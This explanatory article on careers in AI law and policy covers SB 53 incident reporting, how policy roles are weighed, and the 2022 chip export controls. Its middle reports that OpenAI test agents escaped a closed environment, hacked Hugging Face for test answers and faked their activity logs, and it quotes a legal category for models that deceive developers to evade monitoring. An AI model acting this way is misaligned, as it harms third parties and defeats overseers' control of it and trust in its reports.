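# Careers in law and policy for reducing long-term risks from advanced technology

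## What legal and policy work on long-term technology risk consists of

Legal and policy work on long-term technology risk is paid work that uses the tools of government to lower the chance that a technology does harm so large or lasting that it shapes the distant future. Such harms include human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. People in the field call that chance long-term risk. Most of them work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fewer work on engineered biology, chiefly the danger of pathogens that people have altered or built, or on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Their tools, or policy levers, are anything that changes what companies and states do, such as laws, licences, budgets, lawsuits, standards and treaties.

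### Why some people expect such harm, and others doubt it

People worry both that someone could use a capable AI model to do something terrible, such as making a biological weapon, and that a model could act against its developer's wishes and nobody could stop or correct it. California's legislators had both risks in mind in 2025 when they passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Their findings, reprinted in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Engineered biology also worries people because a pathogen copies itself, so one release could reach far more people than its makers could attack directly.

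The 111 national security practitioners surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* voiced urgent concern about catastrophic AI risks and about how unprepared policy is for them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey, so it is weak evidence of how common this view is.

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind an earlier state bill "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Those concerns became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. Still, the breach was far from a catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security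 Incident Is Not Mandatory*, even Arnold and Llerena (2026), who want tougher laws because of the breach, call it "quite attenuated" from mass injury or destruction.

Other critics accept that the danger may be real but would still have regulators spend their limited time on harms that people already suffer. Some existing enforcement addresses such harms. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products and for using algorithms trained on biased data, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

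### One rule, from idea to court

Suppose someone proposes a state rule requiring any company that trains a frontier model to report serious incidents involving the model to the state within ten days. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted broadly similar duties, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

The idea probably starts with a **researcher** at a university, think tank or specialist nonprofit who is concerned that companies know far more about their models than the officials who would have to respond if one went wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, describes the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early but leaves people exposed if it waits. Compulsory reports cost companies little and produce some of the missing evidence,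 so the researcher writes a paper on who should report what, to whom and how soon.

A policy paper's proposals take effect only if people with a vote support them. An **advocate**, usually at a campaign group or nonprofit, looks for a legislator to sponsor a proposed rule, lines up supporters and answers the opposition. 80,000 Hours warned in 2023 that some kinds of rhetoric alienate people or polarise opinion. Companies employ policy staff to do much the same job, and these staff do not always argue for less regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach.

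Inside the legislature, a **legislative staffer** takes over. In the US Congress, personal staff work for one member and committee staff work for a legislative committee, and California has a similar division. The sponsor's staffer negotiates which companies the rule covers. Committee staff write the analysis that other members can read before they vote. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 explains in a couple of sentences that developers must report within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

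By this point nobody has had to settle what a "serious incident" is, and the **drafting lawyer** must. If the definition is too wide, officials will drown in reports of trivial errors. If it is too narrow, they will hear only about disasters that are already in the news. California's drafters listed four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require that harm has already happened. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That last phrase has a definition of its own, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. (The threshold is far below extinction. Laws that people in this field work on often cover much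 smaller harms than the ones that brought them into it.)

The drafter also sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, and must then provide an update every four weeks until they resolve it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

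After the vote, an **agency rule-writer** puts the law into practice by drafting regulations where the statute allows them, designing the reporting form, deciding who may see the answers and consulting the public. The results can look modest. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services' web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the office's portal, where developers and members of the public file confidential reports. The California Department of Technology's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lets anyone comment on what should count as a frontier model or a frontier developer. Singer and colleagues nonetheless expect decisions at this stage, such as how officials sort incoming reports, to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

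When a model does something it shouldn't, **company counsel** has ten days to decide whether the event counts as a reportable incident. Outside law firms also sell this advice. According to a note on SB 53 from the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard counsel's question can be. Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against California's definition, which New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category was left. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company arguably fell outside it. Catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish, since the breach did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena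 concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a state official, told legislators at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to argue but does little to establish catastrophic risk.

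If a state thinks a company failed to disclose something it had a duty to disclose, an **enforcement lawyer** takes the case. In the United States, this lawyer often works for a state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state, who enforces its consumer, charity and other laws. The lawyer demands documents, questions staff, and then settles or sues. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Advocates also contribute at this stage by watching for breaches that officials may miss. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such complaint, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

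A **judge** considers the rule only if somebody goes to court. The company might argue that its incident was not "serious". It might also challenge the rule itself, for instance by claiming that federal law overrides the state's rule (preemption). If the judge accepts the preemption argument, the researcher, the advocate and everyone after them may have to start again in Congress.

### Which of these jobs are legal work

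Legal work means drafting, interpreting, enforcing and litigating rules, and advising the people who must obey them. Policy work means analysis, negotiation, persuasion and implementation. The two overlap in practice. An agency official who writes guidance on what "serious" means in a statute is interpreting the law, even without a law degree, and a company's lawyer may spend more time negotiating with the regulator than reading the law. The table shows what is usual in the United States.

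| Job | Usual employer | Kind of work | Law degree needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | University, think tank, nonprofit | Policy | No, except for most legal research |
| Advocate | Campaign group, nonprofit, company | Policy | No |
| Legislative staffer | One member, or a committee | Policy | No, except as committee counsel |
| Drafting lawyer | Legislature's legal office | Legal | Yes |
| Agency rule-writer | Regulator or department | Both | Only for the agency's own lawyers |
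| Company counsel | AI company or law firm | Legal | Yes, with a licence to practise |
| Enforcement lawyer | Attorney general or regulator | Legal | Yes, with a licence to practise |
| Judge | Court | Legal | Almost always |

The invented rule does not cover two lines of work that 80,000 Hours included in its 2023 review. Third-party evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or check whether a company has followed its own rules. This work requires technical skill more than legal training. Diplomats and staff of international bodies negotiate between states, where no legislature can simply impose a reporting duty and no attorney general can enforce one.

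### Formal and informal power

Formal power is legal authority to decide, and informal power is influence over the people who hold that authority. In 80,000 Hours' examples, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has formal power over exports of advanced AI chips. Most think tanks have no formal power, but their staff can sway Congress or the White House if people there trust them. White House offices cannot make laws, but they steer the agencies that write binding rules. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) applies a similar scale, from formal to diffuse, to universities, civil society and business as well as government.

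After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and on OpenAI's terms. They could examine 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed something irregular weeks earlier, and they agreed not to look into how well its safeguards had worked. An investigator with legal power to demand records would not have needed to agree to those terms.

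An agency's formal powers can also be too limited to be much use. Arnold and Llerena complain that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, and they want agencies to have the authority to refine the rules and investigate. A post at an agency without those powers may matter less than its title suggests, at least until the law changes or the agency gets new instructions.

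In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) followed with next steps on mandatory standards. People in the field call this a policy window, a short period in which a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. A window can be very short. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That leaves no time for years of research, so officials turn to the proposals and advisers they already have. This is the best argument for paying people to work on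 rules that no legislature yet wants, though it applies equally to bad proposals.

Elections partly determine who is in office when a chance to change policy arises. A political appointee is an official whom the government of the day chooses and who usually leaves with it. A career civil servant is hired on merit and stays when governments change. 80,000 Hours puts appointees at roughly a tenth of White House staff. In federal departments they hold most of the top posts, above a very large number of civil servants. An appointee could decide whether the ten-day reporting rule is a priority, while the civil servant would still be there to run it under the next administration. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* cautions that past ties to one party, even a donation, may shut a person out of appointee jobs while the other party holds the presidency.

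### How the field grew

In the 2010s, a handful of people researched this topic, which they often called long-term AI policy or AI strategy. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, lists the research agendas that gave it some structure. Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published one in 2018, and the Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, included AI in another in 2021. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) was an early call for recruits, urging a significant number of people to build expertise in American policy on AI's long-term effects.

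Maas's literature review is more than a hundred pages long. He found that researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. 80,000 Hours made a similar complaint in the same year, and also knew of few openings in advocacy or auditing.

Public attention after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the job market for this work. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models in 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. US state laws then created work for agency officials, company lawyers and attorneys general. Older research groups also kept growing. GovAI, a specialist nonprofit that began in Oxford, lists eleven new research scholars in its annual report for 2025.

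People often move between these employers. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen writers, of whom one now works at the California office that receives incident reports, two at the funder Coefficient Giving and one at Anthropic, which develops frontier models. One of the report's outside advisers has moved to OpenAI. An agency that has to read technical reports benefits from hiring someone who has studied them. But people who advise on a law may soon work for a company that must obey it, and a critic could fairly ask how independent their advice is.

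No sound estimate of the field's size exists. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but this was a columnist's rough estimate based on AI companies' staffing. Tallies of specialist organisations suggest that a few hundred people work in policy, law and advocacy. These tallies include staff at broad institutes who spend little time on long-term risk, and leave out most people in ordinary government posts. For example, a tally of AI organisations would not include Snow, a deputy director in a homeland security division who had to explain to California's legislators why the OpenAI hack was not reportable.

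## How people judge which roles are most useful

Most jobs in government and policy never involve a decision that matters for long-term risk. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) makes this point and urges people to think hard about where they work. In practice, people consider which institutions hold power, then guess their own chances of using it. Economists and political scientists have also measured how much individual officials and staff matter, though in settings far removed from AI.

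### Working backwards from a feared outcome

Someone who mainly fears that an AI system will escape human control would first ask which policies could make that less likely. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring safety tests before a company deploys a powerful system, and publicly funding research to make AI systems more secure and easier to audit. The person would then ask which institutions influence those policies. Congress could make the tests compulsory nationwide, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, develops methods for testing. Finally, they would look for a job, perhaps as a lawyer for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles industry standards, or as a tester at CAISI.

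Which role seems most useful depends on which risk a person worries about. A person worried about misuse might work on liability rules, which make companies pay for serious harm, or on insurance that rewards companies for stronger safeguards. A person worried about war between countries competing over AI might seek a job at the State Department, working on international agreements, or at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports.

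The method is probably most useful for ruling jobs out. One subcommittee of the House of Representatives has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but 80,000 Hours notes that its AI work is mostly about copyright and patents. The Appropriations Committees don't have AI in their names, but they control funding for AI research and for the agencies that would enforce any AI law.

Working backwards can also lead someone to the wrong role. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. Someone who had reasoned from overdose deaths to prescription rules to a job on a health committee would have made no obvious mistake, but would have spent years on work that did not stop the deaths. 80,000 Hours uses this example to warn that AI risks will change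 too.

### Where 80,000 Hours would look first

80,000 Hours' guides cover five kinds of American institution. The table gives their main suggestions and reasons.

| Institution | Where in particular | Why it could matter | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | The White House Office, the vice president's office, and the offices for the budget, national security and science | Steers the agencies and can act within hours in a crisis | Few staff, and jobs that are short and very hard to get |
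| Federal departments | Commerce, Defense, Energy, State, the intelligence agencies | Turn laws into working rules, control exports, fund research | Slow and averse to risk |
| Congress | Committees with a say over AI | Controls spending and passes lasting national laws | Stand-alone bills rarely pass |
| State governments | California, New York, Texas, Florida, Washington | Move fast, and have so few technical staff that one good hire can count for a lot | Congress can often override them |
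| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Those that officials already trust | Supply officials with ideas, and later with colleagues | No formal power, and sporadic influence |

80,000 Hours calls these choices best guesses. It chose the White House offices based on their past influence on technology policy, their formal and informal power, and the career capital they offer, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help people get later jobs. It thinks federal work usually has greater potential impact than state work, but that state jobs are easier to get. Within Congress, it generally prefers the Senate to the House and committees to individual members' offices.

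The guides do not entirely agree about the Defense Department. One names it among the most promising places to work, while another warns of "significant potential for harm" there and adds that 80,000 Hours has recommended few of its jobs. Both can be true, since a department that buys autonomous weapons gives its staff many chances to make good or bad decisions.

Timing and personal fit could easily change the ranking. COVID-19, for instance, opened a policy window, and specialists in biological threats were suddenly in demand as advisers. A patient researcher who would do well at a think tank might be miserable in the White House, where staff have little control over their hours and drop long-term work whenever there is a crisis.

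80,000 Hours generally recommends against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It believes political appointees tend to have more impact. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior, or who have enough experience outside government to enter at a higher level.

This advice is about speed and depends on the belief that the important decisions will come within a few years. It is also hard to reconcile with the same guide's claim that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision-makers defer to experts such as agency staff. If too many capable people followed the advice, agencies would have fewer good officials to promote later.

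Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was less enthusiastic about this whole category in an earlier ranking, Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. He thought work in government and at think tanks that advise it suited generalists but would probably take a long time to have any impact.

### Putting the guesses into numbers

A powerful post is usually hard to get, and an easy one to get may have little influence. One way to weigh these against each other is to multiply four estimates:

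*chance of getting the post × chance that a relevant decision arises while one holds it × how far one shifts the odds of a better outcome × share not replaced by the next-best candidate*

The last estimate is included because someone else would otherwise have done the job. The relevant measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a person in a post and what would have happened with the next-best candidate. A share of 0.5 means the next-best candidate would have achieved half as much.

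Here is the sum for two jobs. All the numbers are invented.

| | Committee counsel | Think-tank researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the post | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a relevant decision arises | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shift in the odds of a better outcome | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Share not replaced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

The counsel's job scores higher, at 4 in 10,000 against 3 in 10,000 for the think tank researcher's. The research job is five times as easy to get and allows work on a decision wherever it comes up, but the counsel has ten times the influence over a decision that reaches the committee. If the chance of becoming counsel falls from 10% to 5%, the counsel's score drops to 2 in 10,000 and the research job scores higher. The two jobs tie at 7.5%, and hardly anyone could say whether their chance of a job in Congress was 10% or 7%.

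The sum also gives no value to a failed application, which is too harsh. Someone who tries for the counsel's job first and falls back on the think tank gets 4 in 10,000 plus nine-tenths of 3 in 10,000, or nearly 7. Trying for an unlikely job therefore sacrifices little if it takes only an application, but a lot if it takes years of preparation that are no use for anything else. The comparison also assumes that the two decisions matter equally, but a counsel who works on a minor reporting rule might do less good than a researcher whose paper influences a treaty.

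People can look up some of the facts these judgments depend on. Pay records, for example, show how long people stay in a job, which limits the decisions they will be there for. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns*, found that the average member of a House representative's personal staff leaves Congress after just over two years. A single bill may take longer than that to go from first draft to signature.

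How far one person shifts the odds is hard to measure, because a vote happens once and nobody can rerun it with a different lawyer. Dozens of people work on any serious bill, and many sincerely believe their contribution was decisive. Even if everybody agreed that one lawyer had saved a particular clause, they would still struggle to tell whether the clause made a catastrophe less likely, since the catastrophe has not happened. In the example, raising the researcher's shift from 0.002 to 0.003 would put the think tank ahead, and no study could detect a difference that small. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a think tank, said that if getting policy implemented is the test, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time".

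The calculation is still worth doing, mainly because it makes people state their assumptions. But a score of 4 rather than 3 is not a good enough reason for someone to take a job they would be bad at.

### Replaceability and harm

The share of a person's contribution that a replacement would not have made depends on who else is applying. It may be high in a state legislature where nobody else understands AI, and low in a White House office where hundreds of qualified people want the job and all staff must advance the president's policies regardless of their own views. It can even be negative if the next-best candidate would have done better, because a person can then do useful work and still leave things worse than if they had not taken the job.

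The shift in the odds can also be negative. The counsel's 0.02 might be an average of a three-in-four chance of improving the odds by 4 percentage points and a one-in-four chance of worsening them by 4. If good and bad results were equally likely, the average would be zero however powerful the post, because more power makes both results bigger.

80,000 Hours thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other jobs in AI governance, partly because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. It worries that officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for opponents to dismiss, or create the false impression that the risks are being managed. A weak testing rule could do the latter if companies passed the tests and legislators moved on to other subjects. Officials might also suppress a technology that would have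 done a great deal of good.

80,000 Hours recommends getting training, seeking advice from experienced colleagues, and avoiding any action that might do serious damage. These sensible precautions help less when those colleagues disagree about what counts as damage. Cold Takes warns that a person's work in this field "will almost certainly be useless (or harmful) according to someone".

### Evidence that individuals matter

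Comparing roles is worthwhile only if it matters which officials and staff fill them. The best evidence that it does comes from purchasing records in Russia. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) used data on 16 million public purchases to study why some public bodies pay more than others for the same thing. The purchases were sorted into narrow categories by analysing the text of the contracts. Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials, so the study could track how prices changed when an organisation switched officials.

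The prices paid in Russian government purchasing fell sharply when a more effective official took over the buying. Officials and the organisations they bought for together explained 39% of the variation in prices, and officials alone accounted for roughly half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as buyers at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about $10 billion a year.

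The same policy also had different effects depending on who applied it. Russia paid suppliers of foreign goods only 85% of their winning bid, to favour domestic manufacturers. This saved about 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, and 0.7% when the most effective quarter did.

This is good evidence that ordinary officials with the same job and the same rules can get very different results, so a law's effects depend partly on who carries it out after it passes. The evidence applies only loosely to AI policy. A purchasing official repeats the same task many times, and everyone agrees that a lower price for the same goods is better. An official who sorts AI incident reports may see few serious ones in a year and has no agreed measure of success.

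Evidence from Congress is more relevant to the jobs in question. Kao and Ji used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, covering roughly 15,000 personal staffers, of whom about 2,800 changed offices. If an office writes more bills after a staffer arrives and the staffer's old office writes fewer, the staffer is probably responsible for some of the change. They found that staffers account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills written by high-output and low-output offices. The share drops to between 20% and 25% for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, stages at which committee staff and party leaders take over.

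These shares are for a whole team of up to 18 people. Kao and Ji also found that one staffer's extra work can largely make up for the absence of another in the same office. But they measured the number of bills, and a replacement who writes as many bills may not write the same ones. On issues that divide the parties less, Kao and Ji attribute 80% of the ideological differences between offices to staff. AI safety may be such an issue, at least for now.

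Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, asked whether staff carry their habits from one member of Congress to the next. They compared members who had employed the same people, using records for the Congresses elected from 1996 to 2008. Members who had shared senior staff were slightly more alike in legislative effectiveness, a score based on how many bills a member introduces, how far the bills get and how important they are. The average score is about 1, and a member's score was 0.043 points higher when the members linked to them by shared staff scored one point higher. Voting records were also more alike, with an equivalent figure of 0.028, but only when the researchers counted policy staff as well as senior staff.

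These effects are small and may not be causal, since similar members might hire similar people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at pairs of members who would share a senior staffer only in the future. If shared staff cause the resemblance, these pairs should not yet be unusually alike. They showed no clear resemblance in effectiveness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as the main result, and Montgomery and Nyhan advise caution about cause and effect. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, legislators with shared staff did not consistently vote more alike. Montgomery and Nyhan also left out committee staff, because the records did not connect them to particular members, so their study does not cover the congressional jobs that 80,000 Hours rates most highly.

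A staffer's influence does little good if the staffer is badly informed, and many are. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey in which senior congressional staff estimated their constituents' views on gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and the minimum wage. The staff were wrong on all five issues, and often thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Staff with more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and mass-membership groups, tended to be less accurate.

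The survey also included an experiment designed to let staff admit something embarrassing without identifying themselves. About 45% indicated that they had changed their mind about legislation after a group gave money to their employer's campaign. The sample was small, at 101 people from 91 offices, and only 9.6% of those invited took part. The researchers also did not measure whether mistaken beliefs changed any laws. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a well-meaning person in a powerful post will push in the right direction. On AI, companies often have the most access. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an online post in favour of advocacy, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society.

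### The dispute over what is scarcest

People in the field disagree about which roles have the fewest capable people, because that is where a person is hardest to replace. The case for research is that people should know which laws would help before pushing for any. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies.

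In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one of a series of posts from 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and called this ratio backwards. AI companies gain a lot by releasing products early and bear little of the harm if something goes wrong. Green-Lowe argued that researchers already understand this problem well enough, but that the political effort to fix it is missing. He wanted developers of billion-dollar models to have to consult an outside party, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before release. He thought almost any version of this requirement would be better than nothing, and that more academic research would do little to improve the chances of such a rule being adopted.

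In the series overview, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he added that the imbalance had left many "orphaned" policies, good ideas that no one had worked out in detail or championed.

Several people replied that advocacy can backfire. One commenter said it already had, because advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, and its adoption of some of them was enough to turn Republicans against a subject on which they had been fairly neutral. Another thought this opposition was weak and could fade, and Green-Lowe mostly agreed. He said the Republican staffers he had met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, and that the mistake had been to rely on an executive order instead of insisting on supporters from both parties. The first commenter still thought the order had been worthwhile because it drew attention to safety testing.

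Another objection was that regulation would push investment abroad. Green-Lowe accepted that the United States might lose a little influence, but thought regulation was still worthwhile. A third critic argued that technical research was more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, since companies would readily adopt a cheap way of making AI safe. Green-Lowe did not object to technical research. He explained that he was comparing advocacy with research on governance, and the critic then agreed with him.

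The ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker evidence than it looks. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a similar figure, about 3.6 to 1, but neither number shows what one more advocate would achieve. One good advocate might need three researchers to supply proposals that survive scrutiny. The value of another advocate also depends on why there are so few. If funders want to hire advocates and cannot find them, a capable applicant is hard to replace. But if funders pay for very few advocacy jobs, each may attract several excellent applicants, and a person who wants to help might do more by persuading a funder to create another job.

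80,000 Hours, by contrast, thinks implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. By implementation it means getting the details right, drafting language that holds up and negotiating between agencies. This view looks more convincing now than it would have a few years ago, when no legislature had passed a law on frontier AI and there was little to implement. California now has a law in force and a governor who wants further rules, so it needs people who can write and administer them. Green-Lowe's argument is stronger in Congress, which has yet to pass a comparable law.

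Green-Lowe's own organisation closed before it could test this. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post-mortem from September 2025, blames hiring mistakes and funders who favoured research and set too high a bar for advocacy. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this argument, and the funders may have been right that other groups did the job better. When a critic suggested this, he replied that donors had told him other organisations were more cost-effective but "couldn't or wouldn't say" which effects they meant or how they had measured them.

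## The 2022 US chip export controls: from a research institute to the White House and the regulator

On October 7, 2022, the US government stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, and announced that it would refuse most applications. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Several of the officials who planned the rule had argued for something similar a year or two earlier, as think-tank researchers. If research jobs can lead to policy, we would expect to see it here. But much of the account comes from those officials and their colleagues, who have reason to present it favourably.

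### From think-tank reports to a rule

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms supply the machines TSMC needs. The United States therefore has a lot of influence over who gets the chips.

The first Trump administration used this influence against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, so that anyone sending it American technology needed a licence. The listing didn't work well. Suppliers argued that their goods were not American exports because they weren't shipped from the United States, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends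 American export law to goods made anywhere with American technology. This let it stop TSMC from selling to Huawei.

Around the same time, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank run by Jason Matheny, urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools going to China. Chris McGuire was leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body set up by Congress. The commission recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report.

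By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, working in the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking tools even before Biden took office. They later added AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling them to China too. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, and Chhabra did much of the work of getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Biden asked for a narrow plan and approved it by early 2022.

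The White House had hoped that Japan and the Netherlands would join the controls, but talks were slow, and Nvidia was about to start full production of a much better chip, the H100. In August 2022 the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. Officials told The Wire China that the exercises made the controls more urgent but did not cause them. That month the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The government issued the full rule in October without Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed in January 2023 to join.

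The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to issue the rule, and its lawyers and engineers turned the plan into regulations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff remarked in a client note, *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), that its lawyers finally understood why BIS's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

### Two careers

Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, before he founded CSET in 2019. He was also a commissioner on the national security commission where McGuire worked. He held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022, so he was there when Biden approved the controls but left before BIS published them. He now runs RAND, a large policy research organisation.

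Buchanan first studied cyber operations and became interested in AI around 2015. At CSET he directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that America should stop worrying about which country had the most data and focus on computing power. Matheny then hired him into the White House on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment, where he became special adviser on AI. The assignment kept him on Georgetown's payroll and later drew complaints of a conflict of interest, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He has since moved to Johns Hopkins University.

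In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled a colleague telling him that he had worked out the theory but "what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan thought this was fair, because he and others had worked out the theory by 2020 and getting the government to act on it took another two years. He also thought officials should face some obstacles before cutting a huge country off from an important technology.

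Both men entered the White House with years of relevant expertise, rather than starting as junior officials and waiting for promotion. Buchanan's former boss hired him. Their path fits 80,000 Hours' advice about entering government at a higher level, but few people can follow it.

### How an export control works

An American export control on a product such as a chip has five parts.

1. **Statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy.
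2. **Control list.** BIS keeps a list of restricted goods, each with a code. In 2022 it added 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.
3. **Performance threshold.** Each entry describes the goods in technical terms, and a chip that falls below the numbers is not covered by that entry.
4. **Licence.** A company that wants to send a covered item to a restricted destination must apply to BIS. Under the 2022 rule BIS presumes that it will refuse. It made an exception for chipmaking tools going to factories in China that belong to American or allied companies, which it considers case by case.
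5. **Enforcement.** BIS agents investigate suspected breaches, which can lead to fines or criminal charges.

Lawyers have a lot of room to shape a rule like this. One section of the 2018 act covers emerging technologies, but it requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to consult the public first. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS cited urgency and chose another legal basis for the restrictions on chipmaking tools. These took effect the day BIS released the rule, without a published draft for companies to lobby against. The public had until December to comment.

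Earlier limits on Americans helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the person knew what the work was for. BIS argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that Americans often cannot tell. The new rule therefore required them to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if they could not find out where the chips would end up.

### The thresholds that Nvidia stayed under

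The least successful drafting choice was in the definition of a chip. Entry 3A090 originally covered a chip only if it passed two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

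*312 × 16 = 4,992*

Nvidia's A100 exceeded the rule's limit on processing score and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, the rule's other threshold, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Because the drafters had joined the two tests with "and", Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China. It could also sell the H800, a similar modification of the H100, although that chip's processing score was more than three times the limit.

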